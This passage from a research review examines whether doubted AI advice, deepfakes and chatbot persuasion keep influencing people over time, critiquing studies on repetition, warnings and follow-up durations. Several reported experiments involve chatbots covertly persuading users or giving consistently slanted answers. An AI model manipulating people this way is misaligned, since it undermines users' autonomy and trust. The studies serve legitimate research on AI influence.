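Orchinik and colleagues tested whether people adjust in this way. They showed nearly 5,000 participants 16 news headlines, three-quarters of them true in one group and three-quarters false in the other. Six of the headlines, half of them true, were the same in both groups and appeared again when participants rated their belief on a 100-point scale. Repetition increased belief by an average of 2.0 points, and the effect was about 1.5 points smaller in the mostly false group. According to the abstract of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, most people in that group showed no illusory truth effect, and some believed repeated claims less.

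In another experiment, 2,484 people read true and false statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Whether a participant trusted the politician was the best predictor of how much repetition increased belief, ahead of how plausible or interesting the statement was. Participants already had views of the two politicians, so this result is a correlation. But their distrust was real, like the distrust many people feel towards AI companies.

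These findings seem to contradict those of Bell and colleagues, who found that neither the source nor the share of advertising mattered. The materials may explain the difference. People can often tell that a false headline is implausible, so participants in the mostly false group could notice that many headlines were false. Bell and colleagues' participants couldn't check claims about invented brands, and an advertising label doesn't mean that a claim is false. Orchinik and colleagues also asked participants whether they would like, comment on or share each headline, which may have made them think more than reading alone would. If the materials do explain the difference, experience of a source's errors protects people better than a label does. No experiment has compared the two using the same materials.

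The argument for trusting repetition depends on errors being independent, and with AI they often aren't. If the resident asks the same chatbot twice and gets 200 both times, it may have misread the same report twice. The second answer would then add hardly any evidence, but it would make the figure just as familiar as an independent answer would. The problem is worse if the campaign leaflet and the search summary also got their figure from an AI system. She would seem to have three sources that agree, but all of them could be repeating one error. A person who distrusts chatbots might discount the chatbot's answer and still find the leaflet convincing.

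### How repetition changes what people think of the source

Repetition may also improve the source's reputation. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four experiments. In the first, 90 people read 40 statements, each from a different individual, and half of the statements were repeated. Participants judged the repeated statements to be truer and their sources to be more credible. In the second experiment, with 65 people, this advantage extended to new statements by the same sources.

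Repetition alone, and not only helpful experience, could therefore weaken general distrust of chatbots. The resident would then discount the next answer less, even on a different subject. But the individuals in the experiments were strangers whom participants had no particular reason to distrust, and Koch and Zerback found that trust fell when repetition looked like persuasion. Whether repetition raises or lowers a chatbot's credibility could depend on whether users suspect a motive behind it.

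People may also come to believe that they knew a repeated claim all along. *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes four experiments by Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach. In each, between 191 and 197 participants saw 25 trivia statements, then indicated which of these and 25 new ones they had known before the study. They were more likely to say they had already known the repeated statements.

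In the fourth experiment, all the statements were false, such as "golf was originally called 'mintonette'", so participants were unlikely to have learned them as facts. Participants still said they had already known the repeated statements more often than the new ones. When asked where they had learned the statements, with options such as a book, television or another person, few took back their claim to have known them.

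For someone who had rejected a claim, this error would be worse than forgetting the source. If the resident forgot where the figure came from, she might still be cautious about it, but if she believed she had read it in a newspaper, she would have a false reason to trust it, and asking her where it came from would not bring back her doubts. But the participants had no distrusted source to forget. They also answered soon after reading the statements, so the experiments don't show whether such errors become more common over several weeks.

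### From trivia to chatbot answers

Chatbots rarely use the same words twice. Pillai and Fazio observe that studies of the illusory truth effect typically repeat claims verbatim and without a specific source, while in everyday life the wording varies. The evidence suggests that paraphrasing doesn't remove the effect. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect size at 0.63 when only the meaning was repeated and 0.36 when the wording was identical. The difference was not significant after they accounted for other features of the studies, and the estimate for paraphrases is based on only 16 effect sizes. But the meaning has to stay the same. A chatbot that estimated 200 injuries one week and 90 the next would probably make neither figure more believable.

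The user's own words may also count as an exposure. Someone who types "Would a lower limit prevent 200 injuries a year?" has just read the claim, even if the chatbot answers that it wouldn't. The effect may be weaker for questions, since Ye and colleagues cite a study in which repetition did not reliably make headlines phrased as questions seem truer. A clear answer that the claim is false should more than offset any increase in belief, at least at first.

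Most research on repetition also uses bare statements, while chatbots give reasons. The chatbot's bare figure is much like a trivia statement, but an argument gives the resident something to evaluate, which should make her rely less on familiarity. She might judge each part of the argument as she reads, which protected participants in the experiments by Bell and colleagues, or she might accept it because it is fluent. Chatbots write clear, well-organised prose, and if people treat ease of reading as a cue to truth, chatbots' claims could seem truer even on first reading. This is an inference from the experiments on fonts and speech.

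Repetition also seems likely to matter less when people already hold firm views. Henderson and colleagues chose statements that their participants were unsure about, and cautioned that their results might not extend to topics people have strong beliefs about. This caution applies to much of the political persuasion that AI researchers study, but less to the factual questions that people ask chatbots because they don't know the answer.

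Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people genuine photographs and AI-generated images, then asked how credible these and some new images were. People found the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether they were genuine or AI-generated. But the study did not compare people who believed an AI had made the images with people who did not. A more informative test for discounted AI advice would attribute identical statements to a chatbot or to another source, and have people rate them both on the same day and at least a week later, when the benefit of having judged them carefully may have gone.

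## Influence from content people know to be false

The resident only suspected that the chatbot had made up its figure of 200. Suppose instead that the chatbot corrects itself a minute later, saying it misread a report, and she accepts the correction. When her neighbour asks whether a lower limit would be worth the longer journeys, she still says yes, because it would prevent so many injuries. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people rely on information in later reasoning despite a correction or a warning that it is false.

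Researchers usually study the effect with invented news reports. *Did he or didn’t he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment, in which participants read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire. A later report retracts this. When researchers ask why the fire spread so quickly, participants often still mention the flammable materials. The researchers compare these answers with those of people who never read about the materials, and any remaining difference is continued influence.

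The continued influence effect can appear within minutes and need not grow, whereas a sleeper effect is an increase in influence over time. If a false report shifts opinion by 10 points, a correction may reduce the shift to 4 points, and a month later it may be 2. The report still has influence at both times, but there is no sleeper effect because that influence has not grown. The illusory truth effect comes from repetition and concerns how true the repeated statement seems. Someone who read about the flammable materials only once, and who would call the claim false if asked, may still use it to explain the fire.

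### Deepfake confessions and accusations

A deepfake is a realistic video, made or altered with AI, that appears to show someone saying or doing something they never said or did. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that tested whether deepfakes influence people who know the videos are fake.

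The first experiment, with 175 Americans, used a deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit to taking a bribe while being secretly filmed in a bar. One group watched it after reading that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise hid the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The warned group's average was 0.87 and the control group's was −0.40, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

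The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added groups who saw the deepfake without a warning or with only a general reminder that deepfakes exist:

| What participants saw | Mean guilt rating | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Confession hidden by noise (control) | −0.29 | – |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 2.43 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 0.91 |

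The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's influence. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so this percentage is rough. The remaining influence was 0.60 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.05.

The general warning reduced guilt ratings almost as much but did not make people more likely to think this particular video was fake. Orchinik and Rand's warning likewise reduced persuasion without significantly reducing trust. Warnings also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched a genuine video of the confession, so a mistaken warning can weaken good evidence.

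For the third experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky used a fully AI-generated video in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The 223 participants, all in the UK, rated whether she had done it, with ratings above zero meaning they leaned towards believing she had. Those who saw the deepfake with a specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw a real video without a warning. Every group saw the confession, so although the warned group still leaned towards believing it, the experiment can't show how much of that belief was due to the video.

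Some warned participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky separately analysed those who said that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said so, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. Of these 52, 54% thought Carter guilty and cited what the video showed, compared with 12% of the control group. In the second experiment, the 47 people who had seen either warning and thought the video was fake gave an average rating of 0.43. This was 0.44 standard deviations above the control group's average, though the confidence interval extends down to 0.03. In the third experiment, 30 such people gave an average rating of 0.67.

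These people may not all have been sure that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" when they classified people's judgments, so some of those counted as believing the video was fake could have been only mildly suspicious. A person who thinks there is a 37% chance that the warning is wrong could sensibly let the video influence them about 37% as much as it otherwise would have.

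Another difficulty is that John Carter was fictional, so participants may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty of taking a bribe even though the scenes are staged. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion.

Two larger experiments in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), each with 1,250 people in the UK, had similar results. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, which included a statement by a local politician. All but a control group then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named the politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed well above the control group's.

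In the second of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction also reduced the video's influence, but the warning made less difference when people had heard that introduction. The video still influenced people who received both the warning and the unflattering introduction about half as much as it influenced unwarned people who heard that the witness was a doctor.

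### Lasting damage to reputations

A fabricated video can also change how people feel about someone without convincing them that it is real. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some participants saw a genuine political address. Others saw a deepfake in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, seemed to give an anti-immigrant speech. Petrova (2026) describes the results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

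Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them. A point-by-point fact-check made the videos even less believable without restoring viewers' opinions of the politicians. Americans who watched the deepfake twice thought even less of Pelosi but found it no more believable, so repetition did not produce an illusory truth effect.

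By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded in both countries. This is continued influence that decayed, the opposite of a sleeper effect. The genuine speeches may also have contributed to the initial difference by improving people's opinions of the politicians.

In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake also gave participants a false belief and harmed their view of a politician, even though they rated it low in credibility. But fact-checks sometimes work much better. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 participants, used fake videos suggesting that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician's reputation and in some cases eliminated it. The studies used different videos and politicians, so it is hard to say why fact-checks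 repaired reputations in only one of them.

Evidence about private individuals is mixed too. In three experiments, Mickelberg and colleagues gave participants 27 short statements about a man named John. Most were neutral, but one described bad behaviour, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife. For some participants, a later statement retracted that claim. The retracted claim still harmed participants' impression of John in one experiment, but participants in the other two discounted it completely.

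False claims might influence people for longer when they fit what those people already believe. Mickelberg and colleagues cite work by Thorson in which a corrected allegation still hurt fictional political candidates, but only among supporters of the opposing party. The Pelosi and Buma deepfakes, however, did the most harm among the politicians' own supporters. This may not contradict Thorson, because opponents already rated the two politicians so low that their ratings could hardly fall further.

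### Why corrected information keeps its influence

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in a person's mental model of the event. The flammable materials explain why the warehouse burned, so removing them leaves the fire without a cause. People may find that uncomfortable and go back to the complete but false story. In support of this, Mickelberg and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect disappeared once people had another explanation, such as arson.

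This fits the hit-and-run experiments well, because there had certainly been a crash and somebody must have been driving. It fits Carter's confession less well, because the video was the only sign of a bribe, so rejecting it left nothing to explain.

A second possibility is that people remember the false information without the correction. *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this might happen. People may never properly connect the correction to their understanding of the event, or they may fail to retrieve it when they later reason about the event. The second resembles dissociation. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants read the warning only minutes before judging Carter's guilt, so they are unlikely to have forgotten it, but they may not have thought of it while making that judgment.

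A feeling may also persist after people stop believing what caused it. Someone who watches a video of a politician defending rioters may feel disgust, and learning that the video is fake doesn't necessarily remove the feeling. This would explain why fact-checks changed what people believed about the Pelosi and Buma videos but not how they rated the politicians. Petrova notes that the videos did not shift people's wider political beliefs. But other explanations could account for this pattern, and any such feeling mostly passed within a week.

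Some researchers see continued influence as partly rational. In the models that Ecker and colleagues describe, people keep relying on the original claim if it seems more reliable than the correction. The influence that remains after a warning would then reflect doubt about the warning rather than a failure of memory.

These explanations lead to different predictions about the resident. If the correction leaves a gap, she should keep using 200 until someone gives her a better number, such as the council's estimate. If the problem is retrieval, the figure's influence could increase as the correction becomes harder to recall. An emotional impression would probably matter little for an injury statistic, but it could matter a lot if the chatbot had told her a false story about a child killed on her street.

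### Discrediting the source

If people can reject a claim because they distrust its source, attacking the source should reduce the claim's influence. Ecker and colleagues tested this on 292 Americans who read five fictional news articles. In one, a health researcher said that a blood-pressure drug also relieved menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then called the claim false, revealed that the drug's manufacturer had funded the researcher, or did both. After a one-minute puzzle, participants rated statements such as "Health insurance should cover the drug for menopause."

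Revealing a source's conflict of interest reduced reliance on its claim, correcting the claim reduced it more, and doing both reduced it most. But even the versions that only attacked the source told readers to disregard what it had said, so distrust alone may not explain the effect. A second experiment found that attacks on a source's track record were less effective against media outlets than against individuals.

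The reason for distrust may matter. In a review, Ecker and colleagues describe an experiment by Barnes and colleagues in which accusing a scientist of dishonesty or a conflict of interest reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims directly. Calling the scientist sloppy or poorly trained had no effect. Doubts about chatbots are often of this second kind, since people think the systems make mistakes. But another study in the review found that corrections worked equally well whether they attributed a falsehood to deception or to error.

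The closest test to discounted AI advice used articles written by ChatGPT. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a misleading one in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The misleading article influenced people's reasoning about the economy whether it named ChatGPT or a human as its author, and the two effects did not differ significantly. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI systems can be biased and invent information. They trusted AI-generated information less afterwards but relied on the article about as much. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it "can make mistakes", shown after the article, had no detectable effect on either trust or reliance.

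In a second experiment, with 620 people, the article cited invented experts and statistics. The researchers discredited AI beforehand, corrected the article afterwards, or did both. Their test statistics imply that discrediting AI removed about 30% of the article's influence (not statistically significant), the correction about 43%, and the combination about 76%. After both, reliance was no longer significantly higher than among people who had not read the misleading arguments. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the influence, but the best estimate is that about a quarter remained.

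The researchers suggest that people who had learned to distrust AI didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Likewise, being suspicious of chatbots in general doesn't help the resident find a better number. The correction gave readers specific objections, but in a direct comparison it wasn't significantly more effective than the attack on AI. All participants answered after a one-minute puzzle, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of doubt lasts.

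### From fabricated videos to AI advice

A video of a confession is evidence only if the person really confessed, so someone who is certain it is fake has no reason to let it affect her judgment. But an argument in AI advice, such as the chatbot's point about stopping distances, can be sound whoever makes it, so continuing to accept it need not be an error. The unsourced figure of 200 is more like the video, because it had value only if the chatbot had a sound basis for it.

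Many of the warnings and corrections in these experiments also identified the particular content as false, fake or misleading, whereas chatbot users usually only suspect that an answer is wrong. If people keep about a third of a video's influence after reading that it is fake, they probably keep a larger share of an AI answer's influence when they only suspect it. This assumes that the answer would otherwise have been as persuasive as the video, which might not be true of a bare statistic.

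It is also unclear how much the results depend on video. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish study in which deepfakes made people less willing to vote for the targeted politicians but were not consistently more effective than the same false claims in plain text. In Dan's experiment, however, fake videos did substantial damage and text-only versions did not.

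Almost all of these experiments measured influence within one sitting. They give good reason to think that content can influence people who have just learned it is false, but little evidence about what happens later, when the effect of a correction may also have faded. The study of Pelosi and Buma is the main exception, and the recovery it found may not apply to written advice. In Soto-Sanfiel and Fu's *Deepfaking the Past*, which used deepfakes of historical figures, memory of the messages and belief in them faded faster for deepfakes than for text.

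## How long the effects of AI conversations last

How much influence AI advice could regain as people's doubts fade depends on how long AI conversations affect people who had no particular reason to doubt them. Several teams have questioned their participants again after two weeks to ten months. Effects on political attitudes mostly faded, while an effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months. One team reported that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments grew over time, but its own figures don't support this.

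### Political attitudes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which language models tried to persuade British adults to adopt a position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and answered both times, 36% of the immediate effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another.

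A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed people for much longer. It compared AI systems with human persuaders, from ordinary online workers to champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

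| Persuader | Effect right after | Effect 5–10 months later | 95% confidence interval (later effect) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Both columns of effects come from the same conversations, so the fall can't be due to different people answering. The AI systems were still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4), but this doesn't show that the AI systems' influence fades more slowly than the humans' does. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the AI systems retained between 3% and 26% of their effect, and the humans between 0% and 26%.

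About 69% of the original participants returned, and the rate did not differ between those who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human. AI's lead over humans held after the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out. The 1.9-point effect compared with the control group is less certain, because a modest difference in who returned could account for part of it. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. Participants had averaged about four conversations each, mostly on different issues, so the result does not strictly describe people who talked to an AI once.

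Some of the lost effect may never have been a real change in belief. People who have just finished a conversation may answer to please the researchers or to seem open to argument. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared.

Together, the two studies suggest that the influence falls quickly in the first weeks and then much more slowly. If an effect shrank by 60% every month, roughly the rate in the first study, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The second study found that 14% remained, and even the bottom of its range is far above 0.01%. This comparison is rough, because the studies used different AI models and issues, and neither measured the same people at both one month and ten months.

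A rapid early loss makes a sleeper effect harder to produce. An influence that falls by about 60% in a month halves roughly every three weeks. In the model with two fading curves, the AI's influence would rise only if the warning faded faster. A warning that removed half of the influence would have to lose half of its own effect within about 11 days, and one that removed a quarter would have to lose half within five or six days. None of the experiments on AI warnings measured how quickly the warnings wore off.

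### Conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a much longer-lasting effect in their first experiments on conspiracy theories, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Conversations with an AI that argued against a theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

Participants in those experiments had reason to trust the AI, because they had been told it was neutral (Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts*). That is close to the opposite of a discounting cue. When the team later told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, it measured belief only right after the conversation. We therefore don't know whether people who knew the AI's aim would have kept their new views for as long. Dropout is a smaller concern, since about 78% of participants in the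 first experiment returned after roughly 12 days, and the rate was almost the same in the control group.

It is unclear why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted when most of the effect on political attitudes disappeared. The amount of evidence can't explain the difference, because the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation in the 2026 study of political persuasion, compared with about 26 in the standard conspiracy conversations of *Just the Facts*.

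How long an effect lasts might depend more on what the evidence addressed. In the conspiracy experiments, people first gave their own reasons for believing a theory, and the AI answered those reasons. Someone who has lost her main reason for a belief may have little to return to, whereas someone who has changed her mind about a political issue keeps seeing arguments for her old view in the news. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of belief using the same AI, the same kind of argument and the same delay.

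*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also reports an effect that did not fade, in this case on intellectual humility, a person's readiness to accept that their beliefs may be wrong. Among 400 participants, a reflective conversation with an AI raised it by 0.187 points more than in the control group, both immediately and 14 days later. The paper estimates that 102% of the effect remained, but the confidence interval for the change over the two weeks includes a loss or gain of about half the effect. A person can also become humbler in general without accepting any particular claim, so this result provides little evidence about advice.

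### Did influence on moral judgments grow?

The strongest claim of growing influence comes from Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each action, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the action again. For four of the actions, the chatbot tried to shift their judgment without telling them. It argued for leniency if they had rated the action above 5, and for strictness if below 5. For the other four, they chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the actions again.

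Teng and colleagues write that the effects "persist and even strengthen", based on larger standardised effects at the follow-up. These ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 right after the conversations and from 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later (the main text gives the highest figure as 2.27). But all of these figures measure change from the original rating. Whether influence grew between the two later measurements depends on comparing those directly, and that comparison showed no significant difference for either leniency (p = 0.69), which the chatbot encouraged in all 47 people, or strictness (p > 0.99), which involved only 26.

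The comparison with the neutral conversations also suggests that the effect grew little, if at all. The team calculated a persuasion index by dividing the change in a person's rating by the original rating, and counted the result as positive when the rating moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. A person who moved from 8 to 6 under a chatbot arguing for leniency would score 0.25. For the neutral conversations, the index measured any rise or fall.

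| Persuasion index | Right after | Two weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 0.087 | 0.158 | +0.071 |
| Neutral chatbot | −0.020 | 0.030 | +0.050 |
| Gap | 0.107 | 0.128 | +0.021 |

The index for the persuasive chatbot nearly doubled, but the index for the neutral conversations, in which nobody tried to persuade the participants, also rose by most of that amount. The gap between the two indexes grew by only 0.021. Based on the paper's test statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the later gap runs from just above zero to about 0.25, so an increase of 0.021 could easily be due to chance.

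The standardised size of the gap may have fallen. The paper reports a rise from 0.18 to 0.41, but its test statistics imply a fall from about 0.49 to 0.31. The gap itself grew slightly, but people's answers varied much more after two weeks.

The index also counts as persuasion some movement that would have happened anyway. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift in those directions on their own. After the neutral conversations, by contrast, these rises and falls partly cancelled each other out.

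Teng and colleagues checked for this by dividing the actions in the neutral condition into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Between the second and third ratings, the neutral actions that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the actions whose ratings the chatbot had argued for lowering stayed about the same. The team concluded that the persuasion had lasted. But the chatbot's influence is the gap between these two sets of ratings, and that gap shrank by a statistically significant amount. For leniency, the fairest comparison in the paper therefore suggests that the effect decayed. For strictness, the gap did not change significantly, and the sample was too small to rule out growth or decay.

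Participants also rated how severely each person deserved punishment, and the effect on these ratings had disappeared after two weeks when both directions were combined. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.23 to 3.94 right after the conversation and was 4.25 at the follow-up. Only the follow-up average was significantly above the starting point, which resembles a delayed effect, but the two later averages did not differ significantly from each other. With 26 people, an increase can easily miss statistical significance on one day and reach it on another.

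The evidence that some influence lasted two weeks is better, though the later gap in the index was only just significant (p = 0.043). Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may outlast that of other people, citing earlier work in which conformity to others' opinions faded within three days. But their experiment had no human persuader, and in the longer study of political attitudes, which did compare AI and human influence, both had mostly gone. Even real growth would not have been a sleeper effect, because participants had no warning to forget and found the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as the neutral one.

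### Acting on the advice

Advice can also have lasting effects when people act on it. The largest study of this is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In it, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

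Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. The rate was 62% even among people who rated their problem as very severe. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. After two to three weeks, people who had discussed a personal problem and people who had discussed hobbies did not differ detectably in well-being.

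These figures don't measure influence as defined here. Someone who followed advice to exercise more might have done so anyway, and the control group reported on different advice. So the 16-point difference means that people were more likely to report following advice on personal problems than advice on hobbies, not that the chatbot caused 16% of them to act. People may also have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

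This study comes closest to testing discounted advice, because Luettgau and colleagues told everyone that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. But since everyone received this warning, we can't tell whether it made people less likely to follow the advice, or whether the warning's effect wore off. People's stated intentions right after the conversation strongly predicted what they later reported doing. We would expect this if most people kept to their first judgment of the advice, though some could still have rejected it at first and followed it later.

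The fourth experiment in the 2026 study of political persuasion measured behaviour more directly. After talking to an AI or a professional canvasser, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When participants made the choice again with a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

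Despite this null result, the effect on donations may have faded no faster than the effect on attitudes. If the AI had kept 14% of its effect, as it did for attitudes, it would still have raised donations by about 3 pence. A difference of that size would be hard to detect, since the interval for the AI's lead over the canvassers alone ran from −2.2 to 5.0 pence. The later choice was also a new request, and some people who had given the first time may have felt that they had done their part.

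An effect on belief that soon fades can still matter if the person acts on it first. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The experiments had no follow-up, but a signature remains on a petition even if the signer loses enthusiasm. Changes in attitudes are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In these experiments, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

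A study of medical care may show a longer effect on behaviour. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients had access to a chatbot for a single doctor's visit, and the link expired straight afterwards. Three to six months later, the researchers could still detect an effect on the diagnostic tests these patients received, though not on how often they sought care. The paper suggests that the experience might have changed what patients asked their doctors for, or led them to consult other AI tools on their own. In the second case, the later difference would come partly from new advice.

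### From accepted advice to rejected advice

The follow-ups differ widely in what participants knew about the AI, as well as in what they measured:

| Study | What participants were told | Interval | Share of effect retained | Lost to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 (conspiracy beliefs) | The AI was neutral | 2 months | No decline | About 22% by day 12 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (political attitudes) | They might talk to an AI | 1 month | 36–42% | Not in the main paper |
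| Luettgau and colleagues (following advice) | Treat the AI's advice with caution | 2–3 weeks | No immediate measure to compare | 5% |
| Teng and colleagues (moral judgments) | Nothing about the chatbot's aim | 2 weeks | No significant change in ratings | 11% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (political attitudes) | Not whether the partner was human or AI | 5–10 months | 14% | 31% |

None of these studies gave a random half of its participants a reason to doubt the AI and then followed up with both groups. In the longest study, participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI, so they could not later forget that the advice came from one. The follow-ups therefore measure how long influence lasts when people are mostly free to accept what they read, not what happens after they reject it.

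Some participants must have rejected the AI's arguments, but the average effect doesn't show whether their beliefs changed later. Suppose that 80% of people accept the AI's case and move 15 points, while the other 20% reject it and don't move. The average effect is 12 points. Ten months later, the first group has kept 1 point of its shift, while the second has forgotten its objections and moved 5 points. The average effect is now 1.8 points. These invented figures are close to the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 in the real data, yet they include a sleeper effect among the people who rejected the AI's case. The real data are equally compatible with those people never moving.

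The follow-ups are more useful for estimating how large a sleeper effect could be. In the model with two fading curves, the effect of a discounted message can at most catch up with that of the same message without the cue. In the speed limit example, people who trusted the chatbot's figure moved their estimates by 50, and the resident who doubted it moved hers by 10. If the figure's effect faded as fast as that of the political arguments, the people who trusted it would still be about 20 above their original estimates after a month, and about 7 after ten months. If the resident forgot her doubts, her shift could therefore double to about 20 within a month, but after ten months it would be at most about 7, which is less than on the first day. If the figure's effect instead lasted as well as that of the evidence against conspiracy theories, her shift could keep rising towards 50.

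## How effects might add up over many conversations

Most people who use a chatbot go back to it. If someone discusses politics with an AI every month, some of the effect of earlier conversations may remain when she starts the next one, so the total change in her views could keep growing even though the effect of each conversation fades. In their 2026 study of political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

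### Four forms of accumulation

Effects can add up most simply when the same claim is repeated. If the resident reads the figure of 200 in five different chats, it will probably seem truer each time, with each repetition adding less than the one before.

A chatbot can also give different arguments for one conclusion. In March it tells her that slower cars stop in less distance, in April that they make streets quieter, and in May that the limit would add only a minute to most journeys. She may reject one and accept the others. New arguments should stay persuasive longer than a repeated claim, but each may still add less than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far people's views moved. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 had about the same effect as going from 20 to 40.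 Nobody has tested whether this holds when the arguments are spread over several months.

A consistent slant across many topics would be harder to notice. Suppose the chatbot slightly favours regulation whenever the resident asks about traffic, rents or food labels. No single answer moves her far, but together they could shift her general view of what governments should do, and a survey about the speed limit would not capture most of that shift. Slanted answers can be factually accurate. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which accurate AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' opinions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes another in which biased chatbots changed political views, but the researchers limited the number of interactions and measured only immediate effects.

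The resident may also come to rely more on the chatbot. She gave its figure a weight of 0.1, but if fifty useful answers about recipes and tax forms raise that weight to 0.3, its next figure will move her estimate three times as far, even on a subject they have never discussed. Growing reliance would therefore strengthen the effects of repetition, new arguments and slant. Her reliance could also fall if she catches the chatbot making mistakes.

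### Adding up fading effects

Suppose that each conversation adds e points of influence and that a share r of the existing influence survives until the next conversation. Just after the nth conversation, the total is

total(n) = e + re + r²e + … + rⁿ⁻¹e = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As the conversations continue, the total approaches e/(1 − r).

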